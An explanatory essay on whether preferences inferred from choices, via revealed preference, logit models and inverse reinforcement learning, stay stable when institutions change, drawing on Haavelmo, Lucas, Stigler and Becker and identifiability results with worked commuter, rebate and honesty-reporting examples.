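# Are preferences inferred from behaviour stable, or specific to the institutions that produced the data?

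## How preferences are inferred from choices

A preference model is a fitted rule that assigns values to options to account for people's choices. Economists fit such models to purchases and journeys, psychologists to laboratory choices, and machine-learning researchers to driving records and ratings of text. Most of these models are then used in settings other than the ones that produced the data. For instance, a transport planner fits a model to the trips people make today and uses it to forecast how many will ride a railway that has not opened.

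People always choose under some set of prices, rules, roles and norms. A model that fits their choices well may therefore describe something lasting about them, or it may describe only how they act under those conditions. We cannot tell which from the fit alone, and the difference matters once the conditions change.

### Revealed preference

The standard economic model explains an action by the person's constraints, beliefs and preferences. An observer can see the action, and often the constraints, but not the beliefs or preferences. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to rebuild the theory of consumer choice without relying on what can't be observed. His idea, known as revealed preference, was that if a shopper takes one thing when she could have had another, her choice shows that she likes the first at least as much.

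A person's choices reveal a ranking of her options only if they are consistent. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman gives the usual condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Under this axiom, if she chooses x from a set that also contains y, she never chooses only y from any set that contains both. If her choices from every possible set satisfy the axiom, she acts as if she always chose the highest available option on a ranking that is complete (it covers every pair of options) and transitive (if x ranks above y and y above z, then x ranks above z). In this theory, prices affect only which bundles of goods she can afford, not how much she likes the goods.

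Economists and philosophers disagree about what a preference ranking stands for, and the disagreement bears on whether preferences can be stable at all. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish behaviourism, on which preferences merely redescribe what people do, from mentalism, on which they are real phenomena that, like electrons, nobody observes directly. Dietrich and List defend mentalism, and so does Hausman. In his best-known kind of counterexample to behaviourism, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when he could in fact have eloped with her. If choice defines preference, Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet. That is absurd, because he preferred eloping and did not know that he could.

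Hausman points out that hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than preferences, so a behaviourist gains little by defining a preference as what someone would choose if the occasion arose. Nobody can say what a person would choose without first saying what the person believes. Hausman also notes that defining preferences by actual choices leaves out every choice nobody has yet faced. That seems the more damaging objection for forecasting behaviour under new rules, since new rules present people with such choices. From here on, "preference" therefore means something that helps to produce choices and that an analyst has to infer.

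### Values plus noise

In real records, the same commuter may take the motorway on Monday and the town road on Tuesday, and two commuters with identical journeys may take different routes. A ranking can represent the first case only as indifference, and it cannot explain the second. Random utility models account for both by splitting the value of each option into two parts. In *Logit*, Train (2003) explains that the researcher knows one part except for some weights, which must be estimated, and treats the other part as random.

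"Random" here refers to what the researcher doesn't know, not to the commuter's state of mind. The economist Daniel McFadden, who brought these models into travel forecasting, recalls in Access Magazine that he began from differences in taste. He assumed that people pursue their own interests, that their tastes vary, and that the cost of each option sets the point at which they switch. Because the analyst cannot observe these tastes, their effects on choices look like chance.

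If the random parts follow a particular bell-like curve (the extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing A over B takes a very simple form, the logit formula:

P(A) = exp(uA) / (exp(uA) + exp(uB))

where uA and uB are the known parts of the two values. Train traces the formula to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from an assumption about choice probabilities alone: the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Jacob Marschak showed a year later that Luce's assumptions are consistent with people maximising utility, and McFadden completed the link to the extreme value distribution in 1974.

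Take a case. Of the commuters who can reach work by motorway (A) or by the town road (B), 71 per cent take the motorway. Dividing P(A) by P(B) and taking the natural logarithm leaves the difference in value:

uA − uB = ln(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 0.9

We can infer only the difference between the values of the two options, because values of 0.9 and 0 predict the same behaviour as values of 100.9 and 100. This difference is measured in units of the spread of unseen influences on choice, so 0.9 is not an amount of pleasure or money. If those influences were twice as large and commuters liked the motorway just as much, only about 61 per cent would take it. The figure also does not show whether each commuter takes the motorway on 71 per cent of days or 71 per cent of commuters take it every day.

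To predict other choices, the analyst breaks the value down into features. Suppose the motorway saves nine minutes and the model contains no other feature. Then each minute saved is worth 0.1, and the model can predict the split between two roads that differ by four minutes or by twenty.

### Sequences of choices

A driver chooses a turn at each junction, and early turns determine which later ones are possible. Machine-learning researchers describe such problems with states (the stretch of road the driver is on), actions (the turns available from it) and a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. A slow stretch of bad road would have a low number. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed sequences of actions. *Algorithms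 for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three methods for doing so, though many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

Structural economists, who try to recover the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour instead of only summarising it, had been doing much the same thing since the 1980s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two fields and finds that they arrived at the same equations. Both define the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything expected to follow. Both then put these values into the logit formula, with one term for each available action, so the logarithm of the odds between two actions is again the difference in their values.

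Economics and machine learning arrive at the same choice probabilities but explain the noise differently. Economists treat it as things the driver knows and the analyst does not. In much of machine learning, it comes from a term that rewards the decision-maker for varying its behaviour, which Rawat and Rust remark is hard to justify as a description of what people care about.

An inferred reward function lets one work out the best action again after the roads, the prices or the destination have changed, whereas a copy of the behaviour gives only the action people took in each recorded state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's argument that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For a person, that claim holds only if the inferred values remain stable when the surroundings change.

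Economists also assume that preferences inferred under one policy will hold under another. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data provide almost no direct evidence of what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences from behaviour under the high tax, then simulated the car market under other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most Danes better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. All three results depend on the assumption that Danes would have the same preferences under a lower car tax, which the simulation cannot test.

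### What else is in the record

An institution here means a lasting set of rules, incentives, roles and norms under which people choose. A setting is the particular situation in which somebody recorded the choices, including its institution, its options and the people in it. In the commuter example, if the roads are free, the institution includes free use of the roads, the traffic laws, employers' hours and any local disapproval of cutting through residential streets. The setting is all of that plus this town, these two routes and these commuters. The next town may be a different setting under the same institution. If the council introduces a toll, the same commuters on the same roads are under a new institution.

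The model above had only one feature, travel time in minutes. But every trip also had a price, which was zero. Drivers had roles too, since a person driving to work at eight has an employer waiting, but not when driving on a Sunday. Norms were also present if some commuters avoided the town road because it runs past a school.

Default options are easier to overlook. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, carried out what they believe is the largest published study of inverse reinforcement learning in a real-world setting. Their model's preferred route matched the one people actually drove on about 50 per cent of car trips, against 43 per cent for a hand-designed scoring rule. The features they name are predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit, changes of road name and road type. But the trips come from people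 using the app in active navigation mode, and a driver in that mode normally has a suggested route on the screen. Some of what looks like a taste for certain roads could be a habit of doing what the phone proposes. (How much, the accuracy figures cannot show, because a model that had absorbed the habit would score well on trips recorded in the same way.)

When an influence missing from the model pushes everyone the same way, its effect ends up in the estimated values. Influences that push different people in different directions end up, roughly, in the noise. Suppose the motorway's advantage of 0.9 consists of 0.4 from the nine minutes and 0.5 from the suggestion on the screen. A model that includes only travel time fits the 71 per cent perfectly but attributes the whole advantage to time. If the suggestion is removed, 60 per cent of commuters choose the motorway, while the model still predicts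 71.

### Four things that can change

Suppose the council now charges three euros for the motorway, and the motorway's share falls from 71 per cent to 50. At 50 per cent the two routes have equal value, so the toll has cancelled the motorway's advantage of 0.9. If that advantage was all time saved, three euros are worth nine minutes to these commuters, which values an hour at 20 euros. Whether a planner can use that figure in another city depends on why the share fell, and there are four possible reasons.

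One explanation for the fall in traffic is that the options changed. The motorway is still fast, but it used to be free and now costs three euros. Commuters care about time and money as they did before, but the toll leads them to choose differently. Economists ordinarily interpret responses to prices this way, and on this reading the fall in traffic is not evidence that preferences are unstable.

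Beliefs may have changed as well. Some commuters expect the toll to clear the motorway and make it faster still. Others wrongly think they will have to pay again on the way home. If the second group is large, the 20 euros partly reflects their mistake and will change as they learn.

The preferences themselves may have changed. After some months on the town road, a commuter may have come to like the slower drive and mind the extra minutes less. If she stays on the town road when the council drops the toll, that would be the sign of such a change.

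The last candidate is how people understand the situation. Commuters may respond differently to the same three-euro charge depending on whether they see it as the price of a faster trip, a contribution to cleaner air or a penalty for driving. McFadden gives a milder example, in which travellers react more strongly to out-of-pocket costs, such as parking charges, than to the wear on their cars, though both are costs of driving. He concludes that perceptions control choices and are sensitive to context.

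Before-and-after traffic counts show only the fall from 71 to 50, which any mixture of the four would produce. The last is the hardest to pin down, because an analyst can nearly always explain it away by redescribing the options. Hausman observes that his preference between coffee and beer depends on the hour, the weather and what he is eating. Economists therefore say that a full description of an option has to include everything that matters to the person. By that rule, "paying three euros as a price" and "paying three euros as a penalty" are different options, and the commuter's preferences have not changed. Such redescription is legitimate up to a point, but without some limit no behaviour could count against the claim that preferences are stable, and the claim would not help a planner decide whether the figure of 20 euros an hour holds in the next city.

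### The rival claims

On one view, a well-fitted preference model captures lasting features of people. People respond when institutions change what they can get and what it costs, but what they want stays largely the same. Hausman lists among the working assumptions of economics that preferences are settled before the choice, change only infrequently and do not depend on how the options are framed. He adds that experiments by psychologists and behavioural economists cast doubt on this. An essay in *Economic Essays in Honor of John Bates Clark* uses the assumption to compare three imaginary families who have different incomes and face the different prices of England and America. It supposes that their tastes are identical, so that they would react identically to the same opportunities. Every difference between their household budgets must then come from prices and incomes.

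The opposing view is that the model captures a regularity that belongs to the institution. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), a history of the ideas behind the reward models used to train chatbots, traces this view to a minority of economists. Albert Hirschman stressed that people have preferences about their own preferences and about one another's. If so, individual preferences are part of social relations, and the accuracy of any model of them depends on the task and its context. Lambert and colleagues report a stronger suggestion from Hadfield and Weingast, that a "preference" may be a convenient summary of people's dispositions, their sense of duty, the norms they perceive and the laws they live under, rather than something people have. On this view, the 20 euros an hour describes commuters under that toll in that town,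 and the planner is wrong to apply it elsewhere.

A third, intermediate claim is that only some parts of a fitted model transfer, meaning that they still predict choices in a new setting. A dislike of wasted time might carry over to almost any road system, while the weight people put on a charge depends on who levies it and what for. The Google Maps model already includes something like this. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and fitted a separate reward function in each, partly to make the computation manageable and partly to reflect each region's routing preferences. The intermediate claim is probably the easiest of the three to believe. It is also the hardest to refute, because any success or failure of transfer is compatible with it until somebody says in advance which weights should carry over.

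## What it means for a preference to be stable

Anyone predicting which parts of a preference model will carry over must first decide what kind of stability to require. "Stable" can refer to at least four properties, and people who disagree about whether preferences are stable are sometimes arguing about different ones.

### Four senses of stability

The commuters in the earlier example value an hour at 20 euros, judging by their response to the toll. Their preference is constant over time if the same people on the same roads still pay 20 euros to save an hour three years later. It is consistent across tasks if a commuter who pays that much to drive faster also pays about 20 euros an hour for a quicker train or a shorter queue. It is similar between populations if commuters in the next town put the same value on an hour. It is invariant if it stays the same when the rules change. In that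 case, these commuters already valued an hour at 20 euros when the motorway was free, and would still do so if the council replaced the toll with a yearly permit.

A preference can be constant for decades without being invariant to the rules, because the rules may not have changed in that time. Danish car buyers, for example, might show the same tastes every year only because the tax on new cars has hardly changed. A preference can also change over time for reasons unrelated to the rules. A commuter may value her time more once she has children, whether or not there is a toll, but a planner who measures that value this year can still predict how she will respond to a toll this year.

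Similarity between places is also distinct from invariance to a change in the rules. If commuters in a rich town value an hour at 25 euros and those in a poor town at 12, the planner has to measure each town separately, yet both figures may stay the same when the rules change. Commuters in two other towns may both value an hour at 20 euros only because the towns have the same kind of toll and the same local attitude to paying it, so the figures may diverge once one town changes its rules.

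Whether a preference is consistent across situations is a separate question from whether it stays the same when institutions change. Somebody who pays to save time on the road may refuse to pay to jump a queue because she thinks it is rude. Her two choices imply different values of time, but a new road charge need not alter either. Another person refuses on principle to pay for anything that used to be free, including museums, car parks and motorways. He is consistent, but if he got the principle from growing up with free public services, he might lose it after twenty years of charges.

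Only invariance answers the question about institutions, because that question is whether preferences change when the rules do. Comparisons between years, tasks or towns test invariance only if the rules differed, since agreement under the same rules doesn't show how people would choose under others. Even when the rules differed, a poor match is hard to interpret, because ages, incomes or the tasks themselves probably differed too.

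### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

Two Chicago economists claimed constancy and similarity for practically everybody. The Latin tag that there is no disputing about tastes usually means that an argument is over once it comes down to a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, read it another way. On their reading, people don't argue over tastes for the same reason that they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. Their case has four premises:

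1. Tastes do not change capriciously or differ importantly between people.
2. People's tastes are for things they produce themselves out of purchased goods, time and skill. (Stigler and Becker call these things commodities. Music appreciation is one, and a concert ticket is only an ingredient.)
3. Each commodity has a cost to the person producing it, which depends on market prices, on what her time is worth and on her skill.
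4. Experience raises or lowers that skill, which they call consumption capital.

If all this is right, whenever two people behave differently, or one person's behaviour changes, we should look for the cause in prices, incomes or past experience. Invariance also follows, because a new rule can affect behaviour only by changing what things cost and what people can afford. Stigler and Becker call the first premise an assertion about the world that cannot be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it helps to explain.

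Stigler and Becker's main example is music. Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker agree that he will listen to more, but they attribute this to his becoming better at listening, not to a change in taste. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours to get the appreciation that a practised listener gets in half an hour. If both value an hour at 20 euros, that appreciation costs the newcomer 40 euros and the practised listener 10. Appreciation becomes cheaper with practice, so people consume more of it even though their taste is the same.

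In symbols, the cost of one more unit of appreciation is

π = w/m − A

where w is the wage (an hour of listening is an hour not worked), m is the appreciation that an extra hour produces, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save in later years by building skill. A falls towards zero as the years remaining run out. A young listener therefore has a reason to sit through difficult music that an old one lacks, even if they like music equally.

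Stigler and Becker apply the same reasoning to lasting changes such as economic development, after which the young usually alter their behaviour more than the old do. They argue that older people have skills suited to the old conditions and fewer years in which to profit from learning new skills, so there is no need to suppose that they are more attached to tradition. The economist Samuel Bowles has developed a rival account, in which living under the old institution shaped what people want. A survey showing that older people cling to their habits would be consistent with both accounts.

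### Can any change be explained this way?

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a Mises Institute article that borrows the title of Stigler and Becker's paper, Gene Callahan (2001) considers someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year. Most of us would say that her taste has changed. Callahan objects that Stigler and Becker define such changes of taste out of existence by modelling them all as changes in consumption capital.

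He has a point, because an observer sees tickets, hours and wages but not skill. In such data, a listener whose skill has grown while their taste stayed fixed may look exactly like one whose taste has grown. This is an identification problem, meaning that no amount of such data can single out one model from the others that fit. Stigler and Becker come close to conceding this when they offer a second way to state their analysis, in which exposure to music raises the value of an extra hour spent on it.

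When discussing advertising, they reply that "more than a simple change in language is involved", because their account restricts what can happen. The practised listener needs only a quarter of the time per unit of appreciation, so she will spend more hours on music only if she now consumes more than four times as many units. That requires her demand to respond strongly to the fall in time per unit.

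With heroin, past use instead makes each unit of euphoria costlier to produce, so heroin use grows only if demand for euphoria barely falls as its cost rises. A tax should therefore cut consumption of a beneficially addictive good a good deal, but that of a harmfully addictive one very little. Saying only that tastes changed gives no reason to expect either result. Stigler and Becker add that economists can estimate the responsiveness of demand separately, from changes in the prices of the ingredients, so the test need not be circular.

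The account therefore rules out some things. But its predictions come from what Stigler and Becker assume about experience, and it is not clear that their first premise, that tastes are stable, adds anything. A theorist who assumed instead that the taste for music grows with listening, at the same rate as skill grows in Stigler and Becker's model, would predict the same hours of listening and the same response to a tax.

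*Demand*, a handbook chapter on why people consume the arts, discusses consumption capital alongside another theory, "learning by consuming", in which people find out what they like by trying it. It also describes Italian survey data in which people who take part in musical activities listen to every kind of music, while non-musicians listen selectively to popular music. Acquired skill would produce that pattern, but so would people discovering what they like, or a broad taste in music that some people already had and that led them to take up an instrument.

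Stigler and Becker call their hypothesis trivial, since it only requires economists to apply their standard logic as widely as possible, and also demanding, since economists can't give up on a puzzle by saying that tastes differ. This seems sensible as advice to researchers, but it is much less help to someone who wants to reuse a fitted model. An ordinary preference model values options such as an hour of music or a trip by motorway, and those values can shift with experience even if Stigler and Becker are right about everything. The tastes they hold fixed are for underlying commodities that nobody observes. If a toll that commuters see as a penalty has a different effect from one they see as a price, Stigler and Becker can explain this too, by adding a commodity such as respectability that the penalty makes harder to obtain.

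### Autonomous relations

The economist Trygve Haavelmo (1944) offered a more modest idea of stability. In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his book on probability in economics, he asked why simple relations that fit economic data so often fail on new data. He compared them to the relation between the pressure on a car's throttle and its top speed. A driver could establish this relation very accurately by running speed tests on a flat, dry road, and could use it to drive. But it would not explain how the car works inside, and it could fail as soon as any working part changed. The laws of friction and heat, by contrast, hold for one part of the car whatever happens in the others.

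Haavelmo calls a relation autonomous with respect to the changes under which it would still hold. He considers all the ways the economy might plausibly work, and the larger the share of them in which a relation holds, the more autonomous it is. A relation derived from several others fails when any of them fails, so it can't be more autonomous than the relations it combines and is usually less.

"Seventy-one per cent of commuters take the motorway" is, like the throttle relation, the combined result of several things. It depends on how much people dislike losing time, how long each route takes, the route suggestions on their phones and the fact that both roads are free. It may no longer hold if any of these changes. The dislike of losing time, if we could isolate it, would be more likely to stay the same if a toll were introduced, though that is a guess about commuters and not a finding from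 their trip data.

Haavelmo also explains how a model can fit well but omit something important. He distinguishes a factor's potential influence, the effect it would have if it varied, from its factual influence, the share of the variation in a particular data set that it accounts for. Price had considerable potential influence on which road people took, as the toll later showed, but it had no factual influence while the motorway was free, so a statistician would have dropped it from the model without losing accuracy.

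This is also why constancy and invariance differ. A relation can persist in the data because the changes that would break it never occurred, but its autonomy depends on whether it would survive them. Haavelmo calls finding autonomous relations an art that takes intuition and factual knowledge. He adds that autonomy is always a matter of degree, since any set of relations might follow from a more basic set that would survive more changes. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a preference is invariant without saying to which changes of rules. The value of time, for example, could survive a toll but not a law that made employers pay for commuting hours.

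### Lucas and the rebate

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas (1976) raised this kind of worry about the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. These models consist of equations describing what people do, such as how much they spend out of a given income. But people's choices depend partly on what they expect, and a new policy changes their expectations. Lucas concluded that any change in policy will systematically alter the equations. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

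His simplest example uses Milton Friedman's theory that people spend in proportion to their permanent income, which is the steady yearly income worth as much as everything they expect to receive. A permanent pay rise of 100 euros a year raises permanent income by 100 euros. If people discount each coming year by 5 per cent, a single payment of 100 euros raises it by only 5. People who spend exactly their permanent income therefore spend all of the permanent rise and 5 per cent of the single payment, and both responses come from the same taste for spending evenly over time.

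Now put made-up numbers to it. An analyst has records of many income rises of equal size. Eighty per cent of them were permanent and the rest were one-off payments, but the records do not show which were which. The average share spent is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81

The analyst reports that people spend 81 cents of each extra euro, and this predicts average spending very well as long as the mixture of permanent and temporary rises in income stays the same. Then the government sends everybody a one-off rebate of 100 euros. The fitted rule predicts 81 euros of extra spending that year, but people spend 5, even though their tastes have not changed. If the government keeps sending rebates until only one rise in five is permanent, a new fit gives 24 cents per extra euro, and an analyst who treated the spending rate as a taste would wrongly conclude that the population had become thriftier.

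Haavelmo made a related point in the discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. He suggested that the value of some parameter may link the past to a new economic regime, and that the link need not be the average outcome under given conditions in the past. Another participant, in the same volume, could not see the difference, since if y is simply a coefficient times x, the coefficient gives the average y for each x. That is true of his example, but in the rebate case the average differs from the stable parameter, because 0.81 is an average over two kinds of income rise, while people's way of planning their spending carries over to the new regime.

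The temporary rebate had less effect than a permanent one would have had, but a temporary measure can also have more. Lucas re-examined well-known estimates of how far a tax credit for investment would encourage firms to buy equipment. The estimates treated any credit as permanent, so they could understate the effect of a temporary one. Firms that know a credit will soon lapse have a reason to hurry, and Lucas calculated that a frequent but always brief credit would raise the stock of equipment they want about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and expected a lower ratio under more realistic delays.

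Lucas thought the models' short-term forecasting record was good and likely to improve, partly because forecasters kept re-estimating their equations. But he argued that this record did not show what would happen under a different policy. He thought economists could forecast responses to a new policy by working out what new plans people would make under it, provided the policy followed a fixed rule that people understood. This method relies on the tastes and technology that go into people's plans staying the same when the policy changes.

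### Are the remaining parameters fixed?

Lucas offers little evidence that tastes are stable. One quantity in his model of inflation reflects, among other things, how willing people are to work more now and less later. He writes that one would expect it to be reasonably stable over time and across economies at a similar level of development. This is plausible, but he does not test it. If years of regular rebates made people less patient, even the corrected forecast of 5 euros in the rebate example would be wrong.

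Economists answered the critique by building models of the whole economy out of households and firms that plan ahead. They call the parameters that describe tastes and technology "structural", meaning that changes in policy do not alter them. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008) tested this in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* by fitting a model of this type to quarterly American data from 1955 to 2000 on output, hours worked, inflation, interest rates and the price of investment goods. They first estimated the model with every parameter fixed, then let one parameter at a time drift from quarter to quarter. In the versions with drift, households and firms know about it and allow for it in their plans.

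The Federal Reserve's response to inflation was weak through the 1950s and 1960s and became much stronger around 1980. Nobody expected this response to be structural, because it is a policy rule. The way firms and workers set prices and wages also drifted, which is a bigger problem for the models. In these models, only some firms can reconsider their price in any quarter, and that share is supposed to be a fixed feature of the economy. But the estimated time between reconsiderations fell as inflation rose in the 1960s and 1970s, and lengthened again as inflation came down. Apparently firms revise their prices more often when leaving them unchanged costs more. A central bank that changed the inflation rate would then change that share too.

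None of these is a taste. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let the policy and price-setting parameters drift, but assumed constant values for the discount factor (how much people value next quarter relative to this one), the strength of habit and the willingness to work longer for higher pay. Their results therefore don't show that Americans' tastes changed, only that a number economists had treated as fixed, much like tastes, moved with inflation.

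They also show why a drifting taste parameter would be hard to interpret. They invent an economy in which people live for two periods and always have a discount factor of 0.96, while the population growth rate changes every fifty periods. An imaginary economist, who wrongly believes that people live forever, estimates the discount factor from the data. The estimates come out above 1, as if people cared more about the future than the present, and shift whenever population growth does. Since tastes in this economy never change, all the drift comes from the economist's mistake.

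Defenders of the standard models explain the price-setting results in the same way. Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, points out that if a model is correct, a change of policy should alter only the estimated policy. If the model is wrong somewhere, all of its parameters are free to move after the change so as to restore the fit, including those that describe tastes. He thinks the one-at-a-time method invites this. When Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let price setting drift, they held the Federal Reserve's policy constant, although they had found that it changed. Price setting may then have drifted to make up for a change in policy that the model had ruled out. (Cogley calls his own complaint a bit churlish, because letting everything drift together was beyond the computing methods of the time.)

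Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez also read the drift as a sign that the model is wrong, but they blame the theory of price setting itself, which Cogley's diagnosis would save. Every model is wrong in some way, so his defence, like the appeal to consumption capital, could excuse almost anything. But it is more than an excuse here, because he and Argia Sbordone had built an alternative model. They let the long-run level of inflation drift and estimated a single set of price-setting parameters from five years chosen to cover very different monetary conditions between the 1960s and the 2000s. With those parameters held constant, the model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a much freer statistical model. It also implied that a typical price lasts about 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months other economists had found in records of individual prices.

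That is fairly good evidence that price setting could be more stable than it looked, although Cogley regards the question as open because the two models differ in several other ways. Neither side of the exchange offers a comparable check for tastes. The economists fixed the discount factor, the strength of habit and the willingness to work in advance, so these stayed constant when the Federal Reserve changed its policy.

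## What choices under one set of rules can reveal

An analyst who prefers not to assume people's preferences in advance has to infer them from behaviour. But behaviour under a single set of rules usually fits many different preferences, however much of it the analyst records, and these can lead to very different forecasts of what people will do once the rules change.

### An honest report

In a hypothetical company, each employee must report once on a project that is running late, and can either admit the delay or hide it. Under the present rules, a year after the report, the company promotes everyone who admitted the delay. Seventy-one per cent of employees report honestly.

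The employee can be in one of three states: having a report to write, holding the better job, or staying in the old one. In the first state, the employee has two actions, honesty and hiding. The transitions are the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. Honesty leads to the better job with probability p, currently 1, and hiding always leads to the old job. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so a reward next year counts for nine-tenths as much as the same reward today.

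If we count hiding the delay and staying in the old job as zero, an honest report is worth

h + 0.9pm

where h is the value an employee puts on honesty itself and m is how much more the better job is worth than the old one. As with the commuters, a share of 71 per cent means a difference in value of about 0.9. Since p = 1, all we learn is that h + 0.9m = 0.9.

That is one equation with two unknowns. Employees may value honesty and not care about promotion (h = 0.9, m = 0), or want promotion and not care about honesty (h = 0, m = 1). Any mixture of the two fits as well. They could also hate admitting delays but badly want promotion (h = −0.9, m = 2). With ten times as many reports, we could estimate the 71 per cent more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which of these explanations is right.

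### All the rewards that fit

The same ambiguity arises in every problem of this kind, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe it exactly. They are generous to the analyst, who knows the transitions, the discount factor and the precise probability of every action in every state. People again choose by the logit formula, applied to the total value of each action, present and future. Their first theorem starts from any function v that assigns a number to each state. For each such v, exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour and makes v the true value of being in each state:

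f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

Here f(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that people take that action there. T(s'|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s', and Σ sums over the possible next states. The discount factor is γ, and λ, which is 1 in the company example, is the size of the noise in people's choices. The total value a person in state s can expect from then on is v(s).

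To see why the formula works, add the discounted future back to the immediate reward. The total value of an action is then λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Since v(s) is the same for every action in a state, it makes no difference to the choice between them, and the logit formula returns the observed probabilities. Whatever v adds to an action's future, the formula takes off its immediate reward. (It takes more work to prove that v really is the value of each state under this reward. Cao and colleagues look at the states where the two might differ most in either direction, and show that discounting leaves no room for a difference.)

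In the company example, if v is 0 for the old job and m for the better one, the formula makes the immediate reward for honesty exceed that for hiding by 0.9 − 0.9m, which matches the earlier equation. The analyst can choose any m, and that choice determines h.

With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to infer. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so behaviour gives us only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. In a road network with 1,000 junctions and three turns at each, we have 2,000 numbers from which to infer 3,000 rewards, so we can choose 1,000 values of v freely.

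The easiest choice is to set v to zero everywhere, which makes the reward for an action the logarithm of how often people take it. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial estimate fits any behaviour perfectly. But it explains nothing, since it amounts to saying that employees report honestly because they like doing so. Serious methods can come close to this estimate, as Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume that the person ignores the future, which is what a constant v implies.

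Noise in people's choices helps the analyst estimate how strongly they prefer one option to another. If every employee reported honestly, we would know only that honesty was worth more to them than hiding, not by how much.

### When actions have new consequences

Institutions often influence people by attaching consequences to actions, such as a promotion, a fine or the loss of a licence. Changing a rule that sets these consequences changes the transitions. Two explanations fitted the old record exactly, one with h = 0.9 and m = 0 and the other with h = 0 and m = 1. Suppose the company now stops promoting honest reporters, so that p falls to 0. Under the first explanation, 71 per cent of employees will still report honestly, but under the second only 50 per cent will.

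Rawat and Rust give the general reason. Two rewards that fit the same behaviour equally well differ in how they divide an action's value between the present and the future, and this difference cancels out under the old transitions. Under new transitions, the action leads to a different state, so the amount taken off its immediate reward no longer matches the value of what follows. Moving 0.9 from honesty to the promotion has no visible effect on behaviour as long as honesty reliably brings the promotion. Their own example is a self-driving car whose reward function is estimated from city driving. If the estimate confuses what drivers want with how city traffic responds to them, the car may drive well in the city and badly in the country.

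For the same reason, a good fit, even on fresh data, is weak evidence about behaviour under new rules. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under the standard models of choice, the ambiguity does no harm while the analyst uses the inferred reward in the environment it came from, but nothing guarantees that the reward will transfer to another environment. If the company tested its model on next year's reports under the same promotion rule, every pair of h and m on the line would pass.

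Analysts usually get a single answer by adding an assumption. A common one fixes the reward for one action in every state, often at zero. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", since a wrong value still fits the data perfectly but may make the forecast wrong. If the company's analyst sets the reward for working in the better job at zero, as in the old job, then m = 0 and the analyst attributes the behaviour entirely to honesty.

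Another assumption is that rewards depend only on the state a person is in, not on the action they take. Rawat and Rust describe a method by Fu and colleagues (2018) that provably separates immediate rewards from future value if this assumption holds and the outcome of each action is certain. For the employees, the assumption means that h = 0, because they can care about having the better job but not about being honest. The assumption, rather than the reports, would thus lead the method to forecast a fall to 50 per cent.

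Fixing a reward is justified in some cases. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust also review, studied readers of serialised fiction and plausibly assumed that a reader who gives up a serial gets nothing further from it. It is much harder to think of an action in the company, or in most institutions, whose value to people we know beforehand.

### Observing a second set of rules

The obvious remedy is to watch people under different rules. Suppose the company ends the promotions and 80 per cent of employees now report honestly. With p = 0 the value of honesty is

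h = ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39

and for the old rule to have given 0.9, m must be (0.9 − 1.39) / 0.9, or about −0.54. On this account employees would rather not have the better job, perhaps because of its hours.

Alternatively, employees may want the job after all (say m = 1) but value honesty less when the company rewards it. In that case, honesty was worth nothing to them under the promotion rule and is worth 1.39 now that the company no longer rewards it. Economists call this effect crowding out.

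The two shares cannot settle the matter, because some h and some m will always match any two shares. A third rule can at least put a fixed reward at risk. Suppose the company promotes half of the honest reporters, chosen by lot, so that p = 0.5. If h and m have stayed the same throughout, honesty is worth 1.39 − 0.24 = 1.14 (before rounding), and 75.8 per cent of employees should report honestly. If only 61 per cent do, no fixed pair of values fits all three rules. (We would expect 61 per cent if m = 1 and any chance of a promotion, however small, wiped out the value of honesty.)

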